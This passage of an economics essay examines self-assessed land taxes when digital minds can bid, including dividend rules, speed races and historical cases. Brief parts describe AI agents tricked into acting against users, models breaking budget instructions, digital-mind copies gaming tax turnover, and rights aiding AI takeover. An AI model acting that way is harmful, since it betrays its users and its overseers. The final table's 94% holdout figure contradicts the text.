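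The split also affects whether she has to sell. To keep the bidder out, she pays 58,333 and receives s times that amount, so staying costs her (1 − s) × 58,333. While she stays, her total income is 50,000, including 10,000 from the site. If she needs 20,000 a year to live on, she has 30,000 to spare. She could just afford the net cost of 29,167 with one digital mind per human, but not the 38,889 with two.

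These figures depend on all sites being alike, rents staying constant, her paying no tax on her savings and the government spending none of the revenue on anything else. They also depend on equal land ownership among humans, which doesn't exist. If only half of all humans owned a site, s would be 0.5 before any digital mind made a claim. A seller would then have 70,833 a year and someone who had never owned land would have 29,167, which many people would consider an improvement.

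Digital minds might also add to the revenue. If each of them brought a similar site of its own onto the register, s would return to 1 however many there were, but nobody can copy land. The tax could also cover computers, so that each new mind added some revenue. Suppose every mind runs on a machine worth 10,000, which would bring in 700 a year. With 999 digital minds per human, the dividend would then be 758 instead of 58. When digital minds outnumber humans by this much, the dividend can't be much more than the tax on one machine.

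### Why equal shares would keep shrinking

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) addresses this problem most directly, though it does not discuss the self-assessed tax. It considers a basic income that digital minds can claim on the same terms as humans. As the minds multiplied, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount that a digital mind needs.

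This could happen even if the minds were not greedy. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that if new minds draw on a common pool, those that reproduce most come to make up most of the population. The population then grows until resources run out.

Suppose that in the example a copy costs 100 a year to run. While the dividend is above 100, anyone who can make copies and collect their dividends profits from each one. Copying for the dividend stops when there are about 583 claimants per site and the dividend has fallen to 100. If the government then doubled the revenue, the number of claimants would soon double and the dividend would be 100 again. Humans would therefore gain nothing lasting from a higher tax or a richer economy, because their dividend would always return to the running cost of the cheapest mind that qualified.

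Digital minds could quickly come to far outnumber humans, since going from one per human to about a thousand takes only ten doublings. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

Paying according to need would not help humans either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to support one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A government that wanted to pay for as much life as possible would then spend the whole fund on digital minds.

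The pool survives if whoever creates a mind has to provide for it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring a bond from the creator or issuing a limited number of permits. They argue that we would accept such rules for ourselves if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. At 5% interest, the bond would have to be 1,166,667 per mind to cover a dividend of 58,333. Nobody would then make copies just to collect the dividend, but only the rich could afford to create a digital mind for other reasons.

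### Who counts as a claimant

Permits and equal shares both require a way to count minds. Researchers designing the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) struggled to find a suitable rule for telling digital minds apart. *Artificial Persons* (2026) suggests there may be no clear way to do this for a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies. In an example from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Under an equal dividend, the government would have to decide whether to pay the assistant once or eighteen times.

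The next table compares the dividend per human under five possible rules, first with nine unrelated digital minds for each human and then after copying has raised that number to 999. For the third rule, a human brain counts as one unit of computing and each digital mind uses ten units.

| Rule | Dividend with 9 per human | Dividend with 999 per human |
|---|---|---|
| One share per mind | 5,833 | 58 |
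| One share per lineage | 5,833 | 5,833 |
| One share per unit of computing | 641 | 6 |
| Humans only | 58,333 | 58,333 |
| Shares fixed when there was one digital mind for every nine humans | 52,500 | 52,500 |

#### Minds and lineages

The best argument for paying every mind is that a digital mind may be as much a person as a human is. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Bostrom and Shulman write that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that the ease of copying may justify different rules on reproduction. Without such rules, a per-mind dividend would also be bad for digital minds, since most would eventually have only the bare minimum to live on.

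Under a lineage rule, an original and all its copies would split one share, so copying would bring in no extra money. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for voting, under which people who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) gives the idea some support by arguing that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests until their lives diverge, after which each has something the other lacks. It also acknowledges that under theories based on the capacity to feel, every copy may count separately from the start.

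A lineage rule therefore becomes less fair as time passes. A copy that had lived its own life for a century might still receive a thousandth of a share because it began as a copy. Shulman and Bostrom also have a principle against judging a being's moral status by its origin. And if copies must share with their original, it is hard to explain why human children should not share with their parents. A government could reply that copies can be made much faster than children, but that is a reason to limit numbers, and a lineage of digital minds that grew slowly could ask for the same exemption as human families.

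The rule would be hard to enforce, too. A company that wanted more shares could train many slightly different minds from scratch instead of copying one. Officials would have to decide how different two minds must be to count as unrelated, and a great deal of money would depend on their decision.

#### Computing and companies

Computing is easier to measure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that counting computations avoids the question of where one individual ends and another begins, although the result depends heavily on how much of the available hardware is in use. There is also a moral argument for using computing as the measure, because digital minds might think thousands of times faster than humans, and Shulman and Bostrom hold that the benefit of a longer life should be measured by the time a mind experiences.

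Computing use is a poor basis for dividing the revenue. The largest payments would go to whoever ran the most computers, and owners would have a reason to keep machines busy with pointless work. It makes more sense to tax computing than to give people a share of the revenue for it.

Arbel and colleagues propose a different unit, the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. They designed it for legal liability, so it could hold property and would have to register. They expect the AIs in charge to protect the company's money and computing power by sharing control only with AIs that have the same goals. The A-corp would work less well for distributing a dividend, because one group of AIs could set up ten companies to collect ten shares, and the money would ultimately belong to the human owners.

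#### Humans only, or fixed shares

Reserving the revenue for humans keeps s at 1 and makes the recipients easy to count. It also has a historical justification, because humans held the sites first and the tax took away their right to refuse a sale. A dividend for humans alone would be a kind of ongoing compensation for what they gave up.

The objection is that digital minds would pay nearly all the tax and receive none of the revenue. A digital mind with no property might be unable to pay for its own computing, while a human who had just sold a site for 833,333 collected another 58,333 a year. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar claims to special treatment to defend oppressing other humans. They also observe that states are usually more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. The comparison would apply to digital minds only if they remained outsiders,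 and some might work with or advise the people excluding them.

A compromise would fix each group's share at a starting date and require anyone who later created a mind to provide for it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%. A tenth of the tax revenue would pay each human 5,833 a year, however many copies were made. Equal sharing would pay the same amount if there were nine digital minds for every human, but more copying would reduce it.

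Shulman and Bostrom also discuss giving humans only 0.01% of resources, and argue that this could be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. This may be true of food, medicine and most other things, but not of land. If site rents grew ten-thousandfold and the revenue grew with them, a 0.01% share would pay each human 58,333 a year, but the rent of the example site would have risen to 1 billion. Growth in rents does not change how much land a human can rent, which depends on s.

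Fixed shares of the revenue would go only to those who existed on a set date. If the government announced that date in advance, digital minds would have a strong incentive to copy themselves before it. Humans born and digital minds created after it would depend on what earlier shareholders passed on to them, and would have had no say in the division.

### Raising the money from digital owners

Recent writers on public finance mostly assume that the revenue is for humans. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that taxes on unimproved land become more valuable as wages shrink, since a tax cannot reduce the supply of land. In principle, a government could take almost all of the rent, rather than the 58% that the 7% tax takes in the example.

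In one model of capital that owners can build more of, taxation works like harvesting a growing tree. A single AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government taxes what remains after the AI's spending and gives the money to humans. A high tax gives people more now but slows the growth of the capital that future payments depend on. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, usually about 4% a year. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax still lets it grow by about 15%, and human income rises at the same pace. In one example where people are less willing to shift consumption between years, the best rate is 11%.

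The model gives the AI's welfare no weight, so it can't be used to decide whether only humans should receive the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood note that the AI in the model could also represent a few rich humans who already have everything they want. If the AI instead represented millions of digital minds whose welfare mattered, the money they spent on themselves would count as a benefit, and the case for taxing them would be weaker.

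Humans would still need some claim on digital wealth to keep up. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a dual economy in which humans and autonomous AIs build up capital side by side. In their model, the human-owned share of capital gradually shrinks towards zero, even if the AIs respect human property. A dividend from taxes on human owners would therefore shrink relative to the whole economy, and a payment fixed in money would soon become trivial. Growiec et al. suggest tying a basic income to total income from capital.

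Which humans benefit also depends on where the tax is collected. A land tax raises money in countries where digital minds want land, while people elsewhere might lose their jobs to the same minds and receive nothing. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, because governments could collect it where people use the AI rather than where the computers are. The user's country would receive a percentage of what the provider billed. But their proposal would exempt business use, so the tax would miss digital minds that worked mainly for companies or for each other.

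Irwin and colleagues also warn that a government that lives off AI revenue has less reason to look after its citizens, as has happened in some oil states. A humans-only dividend would face this problem, because the government would be taxing those it relied on to pay people it no longer needed. But giving digital minds generous shares is also dangerous. If they received most of the revenue, they could use it to buy the remaining human sites. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that rights for digital people could prevent great injustices, but that some of those rights could help them take over by giving them more legitimate power.

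Governments could give people shares in a public investment fund instead of a yearly payment, an approach economists call universal basic capital. Korinek and Lockwood favor such schemes because they pay out more if AI transforms the economy and don't discourage investment the way taxes on capital do. Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. The shares would also need to be exempt from the self-assessed tax. Posner and Weyl include corporate securities among the assets the tax could cover, so without an exemption, a digital mind could force a human to sell her shares as well as her land.

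## Whether slower humans could set prices safely

Digital minds could profit at human owners' expense simply by being faster, even if they were no richer. A declared price is an offer to sell that anyone can accept at any time. If news suddenly makes a site more valuable, a buyer who acts before the owner raises the price can still buy the site at the old one.

### A price that was right yesterday

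Suppose the owner of the example site declares 83,333, which is what the site is worth to her and to any other buyer. One night, a power company announces a new line through the district, and the site rent doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 a year. The site is now worth 166,667. A digital mind reads the announcement, searches the register and buys the site for 83,333 while the owner is asleep. It has no better use for the land than she does, but it gains 83,333 because it acted before she could raise her declared price.

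If she had heard first, she would have raised her price to 166,667. Her tax would have gone up from 5,833 to 11,667 a year, and she would have kept 8,333 a year from the site instead of 4,167.

Bad news brings no matching benefit, because if the site's value halved, nobody would buy it for 83,333 and she would bear the loss. Suppose doubling and halving are equally likely. The site will be worth either 166,667 or 41,667, an average of 104,167. But an owner who always loses the site after good news ends up with either 83,333 or 41,667, an average of 62,500. Commenters in an online discussion of the tax raise the same problem with a mine when a new use is suddenly found for its metal, and with an umbrella when it starts to rain.

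She could guard against this by declaring 166,667 all the time, but until the power line came, the tax would be more than the site earned.

Slow sellers can also lose out in an ordinary market, where a buyer who knows about the power line might offer a farmer slightly more than the usual price and hope she hasn't heard. But she can treat the offer as a warning and wait to sell until she finds out why someone wants her land. Under the tax, she may not learn that anyone wants it until it has been sold.

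One of Posner and Weyl's rules would make this worse. An owner who noticed a buyer's interest might raise her price, so they suggest letting the buyer freeze the price during an inspection by paying about 1% of it. A digital mind that was expecting the power company's decision could pay 833 to hold the example site at 83,333, then buy it only if the decision was favorable.

Posner and Weyl don't think pricing would be too hard for ordinary people, who already choose pensions and time house sales by instinct or with advice. They also say small mistakes would cost little, which is true in their kind of model. At a 10% tax, the owner in the earlier table who values her asset at 70,000 does best to declare 80,000. If she declares 78,000 by mistake, she loses only 40 a year on average. But buyers in that model turn up at random. Digital minds that searched the whole register would go straight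 to the most outdated prices.

### Speculators who sell back to the owner

Hanson thinks that people who buy underpriced property could be useful. On Overcoming Bias, he describes a speculator who buys a property without wanting to use it. The old owner might have a month to hand it over, but the speculator owns it from the day of the sale and has to declare a new price. If the property is worth more than that to the old owner, she can buy it back before she has moved out. The speculator can expect a profit if

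Q(P2 − P1) > (1 − Q)(T + P1 − P0)

Here P1 is the owner's declared price and P2 is the speculator's. Q is the chance that the owner declared too little and will pay P2 to get the property back. If she won't, the speculator sells it to a third party for P0. T is the speculator's transaction cost. The left side is the expected gain from selling the property back, and the right side is the expected loss from selling it to a third party instead.

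Suppose a woman would not sell her house for less than 120,000, although other people would pay only 75,000. She declares 80,000, which saves her 2,800 a year in tax compared with declaring 120,000. A speculator buys the house at that price and declares 100,000. If she buys it back, the speculator makes 20,000. If she doesn't, the speculator loses 5,000 on the resale and, say, another 5,000 in transaction costs. The purchase is profitable on average if Q, the chance that she buys the house back, is more than one third. A digital mind that automated the work might cut the transaction costs to 500, and Q would then only need to be above 22%. It might also be good at estimating Q, for instance from how long she had lived there.

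In this case, speculation corrects a price that the owner knew was too low. The risk of paying 20,000 to get her house back gives her a reason to declare what it is worth to her. Hanson adds that if society expected honest declarations, people might feel little sympathy for owners who lost money this way.

In the power line case, by contrast, P1 is 83,333, P0 is 166,667 and transaction costs are 5,000, so the right side of the condition, T + P1 − P0, equals −78,333. The purchase is therefore profitable even if Q is zero. The owner had declared the site's true value and would have raised her price when she read the news. By buying before she does so, the speculator brings the public an extra 16 in tax for each day the owner would have taken to react, and costs the owner 83,333.

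Many real cases would fall between these two. An owner who has not looked at her declared price for five years has been slow to update it, but she has also been saving tax.

Competition between speculators would help her little, since the first to accept her old price gets the site and can immediately declare its full value. Waiting for the buyer to lower its price before the month ran out might work against a speculator with no use for the land, but it would not work against a digital mind that could use the site or easily sell it to another. In *Fix Zoning Via Self-Set Tax Package Buys*, Hanson worries about something similar when an investor buys a whole district, changes its zoning and tries to sell most of it back. The former owners might expect the investor to be desperate to sell, and bargain hard.

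### How fast traders profit from slow ones

Stock exchanges also run on standing offers, and some of their traders are far faster than others. When news makes an offer out of date, fast traders race to accept it while the trader who made it tries to cancel it. Ordinary trading records show only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified the races directly from 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages, which included the failed attempts. The messages covered the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 days in 2015.

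For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. Of the offers accepted in races, all other traders had posted 58% but accepted only about 20%. The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

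Budish and two other economists had already shown that when an exchange handles orders one at a time, somebody profits from outdated offers even if everyone hears the news at the same moment. In one version of their model, whenever a slow trader's offer becomes outdated, a faster trader accepts it before the slow trader can withdraw it.

Traders who make offers protect themselves by asking for slightly better terms, and they can stop whenever they like. Owners under the self-assessed tax would have to keep an offer open permanently and pay tax on any safety margin in the price. News that changes a particular site's value is much rarer than news that moves a share price, so there would be far fewer races over land. But an owner who lost a race could lose a large part of her wealth instead of £2.

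Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. An exchange could do this with frequent batch auctions, which collect all the orders from a short period and process them together, so that traders compete on price instead of speed. A property register could do the same if it dropped its first-come, first-served rule and processed each week's bids together. If several digital minds wanted the example site after the power line announcement, they would bid it up to about 166,667, and the owner would receive that amount even if she had done nothing all week.

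### What happens when AI agents bargain for people

Human owners could also use AI agents to keep up with faster buyers. Experiments suggest the agent's quality would matter, especially for sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over products that included cars and real estate. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it got 9.5% less on average than a strong seller did, and the worst seller got 14% less. Weak buyers paid only about 2% more than strong ones. Weak models also broke their instructions more often. One agreed to pay more than its user's budget in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%.

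Those models are now old, and no real goods changed hands. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without further human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the 186 deals from one run. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by a small model, Haiku 4.5, instead of the more capable Opus 4.5.

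For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku had sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A landholder with a poor pricing agent might therefore keep using it for years.

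Buying the most capable model may not solve the problem. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. Between two OpenAI models, the more capable one got a larger share of the gains. But when the companies' best models faced each other, Alibaba's kept 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's kept 48%.

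Liang and Xu also found that the division of the gains depended far more on how patient the agents were told to be than on which model they used. Patience would help a human landholder in an ordinary sale, because she can wait for a better offer, but it wouldn't help under the self-assessed tax, where the buyer doesn't have to negotiate. Her agent's skill would instead go into choosing a price and keeping it up to date.

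Speed can matter even when agents have time to compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopping for their users strongly preferred the first proposal they received, which gave the fastest businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even in one of the best results, an agent chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13% of the time. If an owner's agent had the same bias, the quickest bidder could win with a mediocre offer.

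*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies: giving everyone a basic agent service and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. A government could provide every landholder with a free pricing agent. Matching agents by ability would be harder, because the tax lets anyone buy.

### Giving owners more time

Several proposals would slow sales or let owners correct their mistakes. Each has to deal with two situations. In the first, the power line has made the site worth 166,667 to everybody, including the owner. In the second, the richer digital mind from the earlier sections will pay up to 833,333, and the tax on that price is more than the owner's whole income.

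#### Notice periods

Posner and Weyl would give owners a few months to move out. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Combining the best of Georgian and Harberger taxes* suggests leaving enough time between payment and transfer for the owner to move out amicably or ask a court to stop the sale. Under either rule, she wouldn't have to leave overnight. But unless she won in court, she would still get only 83,333 for a site worth 166,667, because the sale would already have fixed the price.

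A notice period before the sale would help her more, if she could use it to raise her price. She would then declare 166,667 and keep the site. One of the commenters who discussed the mine and the umbrella objected that, under a rule like this, every owner could declare a low price and raise it only when somebody made an offer, so bidders would get nothing for correcting prices. Others suggested charging the owner back tax, or giving the bidder a fee or a share of the extra tax. In the power line case, a full year of back tax would be only 5,833.

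None of this would help her to match an offer of 833,333.

#### Ownership intervals

Posner and Weyl would let an owner reserve her property for a year or two, during which she could raise her declared price but not lower it. Someone could still claim the property at the current price, but would have to wait until the end of that period to take it.

If a digital mind claimed the example site on the night of the announcement, with 18 months of the interval left, the owner would keep paying tax on 83,333 while the site earned 20,000 a year. She would gain 15,000 from the power line before she had to leave, and the digital mind would get the rest of the gain. The rule would also hurt her if the news were bad, because she could not lower her price to reduce her tax.

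A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed letting owners set a single price for several years of uninterrupted ownership. Anyone who wanted the land for one day in the middle would have to pay for the damage to the whole period. That would protect an owner's plans from brief interruptions, but a digital mind that wanted the land permanently could still buy all the years.

#### Paying 1% to take a property back

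Hanson's *Fine Grain Futarchy Zoning Via Harberger Taxes* proposes letting an owner undo a sale if she acts quickly and pays 1% of the buyer's declared price. He describes the 1% as the cost of a fair warning that her price was too low. After the power line announcement, she could get the site back for 1,667 and then declare its new value. This would remedy a single mistake very well.

The fee would be 8,333 against the richer bidder, and somebody could take the site again the following week unless she declared 833,333. Four fees would cost more than the 30,000 a year she has left after living costs. A rich buyer could also abuse the rule by declaring 10 million, which would raise the fee to 100,000. If she had a week to respond, the buyer would pay only about 13,400 in tax before it could lower the price again.

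An earlier version of the rule set the fee at 1% of the owner's declared price. The fee would be only 833 here, and the buyer could not inflate it, but owners would have less reason to declare honestly.

Hanson later decided that the rule was mostly unnecessary, because speculators would keep prices from falling far behind. After a sale, the owner and the buyer could take turns raising the price until one of them gave up. In the power line case, however, the buyer can immediately declare the full 166,667, so the owner would have to pay 83,333 more than she had just received to buy the property back. Hanson also decided in 2021 that the 1% rule should not apply when somebody buys many properties as a block, because it would bring back the holdout problem.

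#### Limiting how fast the tax can rise

*Highlight*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, goes further. Bidders would deposit the full amount of their bids, and an owner's tax would depend on the highest bid. She could sell to that bidder at any time, but nobody could force her to sell while she kept paying the tax. A cap could also limit how fast the tax rises, for example by letting it double at most once a week.

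This solves the problem of outdated prices, because there is no declared price for a fast buyer to exploit. After the power line announcement, bidders would offer up to 166,667, and the owner could either accept or pay tax on that amount. But according to the post, the rule would be much less useful for assembling land, because owners could hold out again.

The cap gives her very little time against the digital mind, because her tax could rise from 5,833 a year to the full 58,333 in the fourth week. When her money ran out, she would at least receive 833,333 instead of 83,333. If the tax could double only once a decade, she could stay much longer, but that would limit the tax itself rather than give slow owners time to react.

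#### AI agents that set the price

Posner and Weyl expected software to suggest prices for people's possessions and let owners change the prices at any time. An AI agent could also watch for news all night and raise the price of the example site to 166,667 within a second of the announcement. But the owner would still lose the site if the buyer's agent was slightly faster. Pricing agents would therefore work best alongside a notice period or a weekly auction, which would make tiny differences in speed irrelevant.

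An agent would also need to know how much its user wanted to keep her home. The agents in Project Deal worked from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes, and one of them bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic also warns that outsiders might trick trading agents into giving away information or doing things their users don't want. If a buyer tricked an owner's agent into declaring a low price for even a second, the owner could lose her home.

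Better software could fix all these faults without making the land any cheaper to keep. A perfect agent would immediately declare a price high enough to stop the digital mind from buying the land, but the owner couldn't pay the tax at that price.

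## What happened where declared prices could force a sale

New Zealand and Taiwan both had laws under which the state could buy land at the price its owner had declared for tax. Racehorse owners have long faced a similar risk from private buyers, and economists have tested the tax on students in a laboratory. None of these cases involved digital minds, but they give some evidence of how people set prices when they could be forced to sell at the price they declare.

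### The Cheviot estate

In December 1891, the trustees of the late William Robinson sent New Zealand's Commissioner of Taxes a return for the Cheviot Hills estate, about 85,000 acres of farmland and pasture in the South Island. They valued it at £260,220 under a new tax law, the Land and Income Assessment Act. The commissioner assessed it at £304,826, 17% more.

The trustees of the Cheviot Estate initiated its sale to the Crown. According to the preamble to New Zealand's *Cheviot Estate Disposition Act 1893*, they told the commissioner in October 1892 to reduce his assessment to their figure or buy the land at that price. He chose to buy, the Governor approved the purchase in December, and the Crown took over the estate in April 1893 for £260,220.

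Papers Past's *The Cheviot Estate*, a newspaper summary of the official letters from July 1893, describes three months of inspections and telegrams before the government bought the estate. One official called Cheviot "the finest estate in the Middle Island", but another wrote a report so ambiguous that the Premier thought it hostile to the assessment. The three inspectors' totals came to about £296,000, £301,000 and £323,000. If they were right, the state paid 12 to 19% less than the estate was worth. But the inspectors worked for the government, which was the buyer and wanted to defend the assessment they were checking.

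The trustees could have kept the estate by accepting the assessment. The disputed £44,606 would have added £446 a year to their tax bill for each percentage point of the tax rate. They seem to have been comfortable with the sale, since they immediately lent the government £200,000 of the price for six months at 4.5% interest.

Fennell pointed out that under the self-assessed tax, each owner gives everyone else an option to buy. The Cheviot trustees used something closer to an option to sell, although the commissioner could have avoided buying by lowering his assessment. Such a rule discourages officials from valuing land too highly, because they may have to buy it at the owner's stated value.

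An owner who wanted to stay would gain little from telling officials to accept her valuation or buy the site. Suppose the owner in the running example paid an ordinary property tax of 1%, and bidding by digital minds led officials to assess her site at 1,666,667. The site is worth 166,667 to her. If she made that demand, officials would probably buy, since they could resell the site for ten times her figure. She would do better to accept the higher assessment and pay the tax on it.

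The new law divided Cheviot's rural land into three roughly equal parts, one for sale at auction and two for different kinds of lease, and limited the size of each plot. According to NZHistory's *State buys Cheviot Estate*, the Liberal government wanted to break up large estates for small farmers, who were among its main supporters. By 1911 it had bought 209 estates for £6 million, mostly at generous prices, and had used compulsory powers only 13 times. We can learn little about declared prices from those later purchases, because the government usually made the owner an offer.

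### Taiwan's declared land values

Taiwan tried Sun Yat-sen's version of the tax on a much larger scale. *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture* (Lam and Tsui 1998) lists the four parts of a 1954 statute based on his ideas: officials would assess land fairly, owners would pay tax on a declared value, the government could buy at that value, and the public would share in later increases. Private buyers could not force a sale.

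The government began enforcing the statute in 60 urban areas in 1956. By 1964 it had not used its right to buy at the declared value, because of what Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) calls "technical difficulties". The basic tax rate was 1.5% at first and 0.7% after 1958, with higher rates for people who owned a lot of land.

A revised law in 1964 raised the rates to between 1.5 and 7%, or 1% for people living on small plots of their own. It also gave owners a clearer idea of how much they could safely understate. If an owner declared a value at least 20% below the official assessment, the government could either buy the land at that price or tax it at the assessed value. Local governments published their assessments in July and gave owners a month to respond. Owners of 97% of the urban land did so, with these results:

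| Declared value | Share of declarations |
|---|---|
| Above the assessed value | 0.87% |
| Equal to the assessed value | 34.55% |
| 80% of the assessed value | 64.44% |
| Below 80% of the assessed value | 0.14% |

Nearly two thirds of the declarations were at 80% of the assessment, which officials in practice treated as safe, and almost all the rest repeated the assessment. A family attached to its house and a speculator with an empty plot would both have had good reason to declare 80%, so the figures contain almost no information about what the land was worth to its owners. Even the few owners who declared less faced little risk at first, because the government gave them 15 days to reconsider.

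Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, used data from 1954 to 1977 to test whether owners' declared values would be an accurate basis for compensation when the state takes land. Most owners had declared less than market value. Chang considers this rational, mainly because the chance of a compulsory purchase was much lower than the tax rate.

The pricing formula predicts this. With a tax rate of 1.5% and one chance in a thousand that the state will take her land, an owner saves 15 a year in tax for each 1,000 she takes off her price and loses only 1 on average. She therefore keeps lowering it until another rule stops her, which in 1964 was the 80% threshold.

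Under-declaring hurt the few owners whose land the state took. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Big data" and takings compensation in Taiwan*, Chang describes Taiwan's past practice as "systematic under-compensation". An owner who declared 80,000 instead of 100,000 at a 1.5% tax would have saved 300 a year. After twenty years she would have saved 6,000, but if the state then bought her land, it would pay her 20,000 less. A supporter of the tax could argue that she chose that risk, and that most of her neighbours took it and gained.

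#### Why eager bidders would reverse the result

Taiwanese owners declared too little because the chance of a sale was far below the tax rate. Digital bidders would raise that chance far above the tax rate. By the same formula, the owner of the example site would then declare far more than it was worth to her, until she reached the most the bidder would pay or could no longer afford the tax.

Taiwan's experience is therefore a poor guide to how high human owners' tax bills would be, but it does suggest a danger in the transition. Average land values in the 1964 assessments were three to six times as high as in 1956. If owners' old figures still stood just before the new assessments, the government could have bought a lot of land for a third to a sixth of its new value. It never did, but digital minds with the same right might have bought most of the registered land in a day.

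Buying land would also be much easier for digital minds. The Taiwan Land Bureau needed 12,000 workers to collect the declarations of 1964, and near the end most clerks worked until midnight. Software could compare every declared price with recent sales in minutes. A private bidder would also have more reason to look for underpriced sites, because it would keep any profit, while an official who found one would only have created more work for the office.

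Lam and Tsui describe how Taiwanese developers sold property between their own companies at inflated prices, then used those prices to mislead buyers of the plots next door. Copies of one digital mind could do something similar under Posner and Weyl's proposal, in which the tax rate for each category of property would depend on how often it changed hands. The copies could trade a few sites among themselves to raise the turnover, and so the tax that human owners paid. The copies would pay the higher rate too, but that might not matter much while they owned little land.

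#### How the Taiwanese tax changed

Taipei did buy some land under a related rule. When land prices soared in 1980, the city taxed empty plots that already had roads and public services at two to five times the normal rate. If an owner left such a plot unused past a deadline, the government could buy it. Taipei bought 117 plots, averaging about 164 square metres. Officials' assessments set the price, not owners' declarations, and since the plots were empty, nobody lost a home.

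The ordinary land tax became very light. By 1998, local officials were announcing the taxable values themselves, and the government had lowered the rates several times under political pressure. Small owner-occupied plots paid 0.2%, and farmland paid nothing. Some scholars put the effective rate at about 0.07%. Lam and Tsui think such a low tax encouraged speculation. It also shows that landowners with votes could protect themselves through politics. Human landholders could protect themselves this way only while they had enough political influence.

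The boom that would have tested declared prices came after Chang's period. Between 1985 and 1990, Taipei's housing prices rose almost fivefold, while income per person rose about two and a half times. If owners had been paying a fixed percentage of the full market price to keep buyers away, the tax would have roughly doubled as a share of the average income. In practice, most owners owed very little tax and could refuse any private offer.

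### Private buyers

In horse racing, private buyers can force a sale. Every horse in a claiming race has a price, and another qualified owner can buy it at that price by putting in a claim before the start. No tax discourages high prices, but racecourses group horses by price, so an owner who asks too much for a modest horse has to race it against better ones. An owner who enters a good horse at a low price is more likely to win prize money but may lose the horse to a buyer.

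Claiming races meet Epstein's condition that owners should lose something whether they overstate or understate the value, and racing people treat the resulting sales as a normal part of the business. But an owner who can't bear to lose a particular horse can keep it out of these races, and so in effect has a right to refuse a sale. A landholder under the self-assessed tax could not withdraw her farm from the register.

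Software designers have borrowed the tax for digital assets. *Unihedge* (2021), for example, describes a design for a prediction market (a market where people bet on future events or prices) that would run on these rules, but a design is not evidence of how the rules work in practice. Even a successful market of this kind would mostly show how traders price bets they chose to make, which another buyer can take over without forcing them to move house.

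### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can create the forced sales that were rare in Taiwan. In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (2018), DeSantis, McCarter and Winn recruited 210 students to play buyers and sellers of land. Each buyer needed one plot from each of four sellers, and the project was worthless without all four. In play money, a plot was worth between 100,000 and 150,000 to its seller, and the complete set between 300,000 and 1,250,000 to the buyer. Participants knew these ranges but not one another's exact values.

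DeSantis and colleagues compared three sets of rules, with 30 negotiations under each:

- In ordinary bargaining, the buyer made offers for up to five rounds, and sellers could refuse. Each extra round reduced the buyer's earnings.
- Under the second set of rules, the bargaining was the same, but a seller who refused an offer and kept the land paid tax on the highest offer she had refused.
- Under the third, each seller declared a price and paid tax on it. A computer program bought all four plots if the declared prices added up to less than its value for the project.

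The tax on declared prices followed the theory closely. When a seller raised her declared price slightly, her tax rose by the increase multiplied by the chance of a sale. A seller who took the other sellers' prices as given would therefore do best to declare what her plot was worth to her.

Hardly any sellers held out. The table counts a seller as holding out if she refused an offer above her own value, after tax, or declared a price above it. "Worthwhile projects" are the 24 out of 30 in which the land was worth more to the buyer than to the sellers.

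| Result | Ordinary bargaining | Tax on refused offers | Tax on declared prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who held out | 48% | 52% | 94% |
| Worthwhile projects completed | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 41% | 50% | 92% |
| Buyers' total gain | 0.2 million | 3 million | 5.6 million |
| Sellers' total gain | 3.5 million | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |

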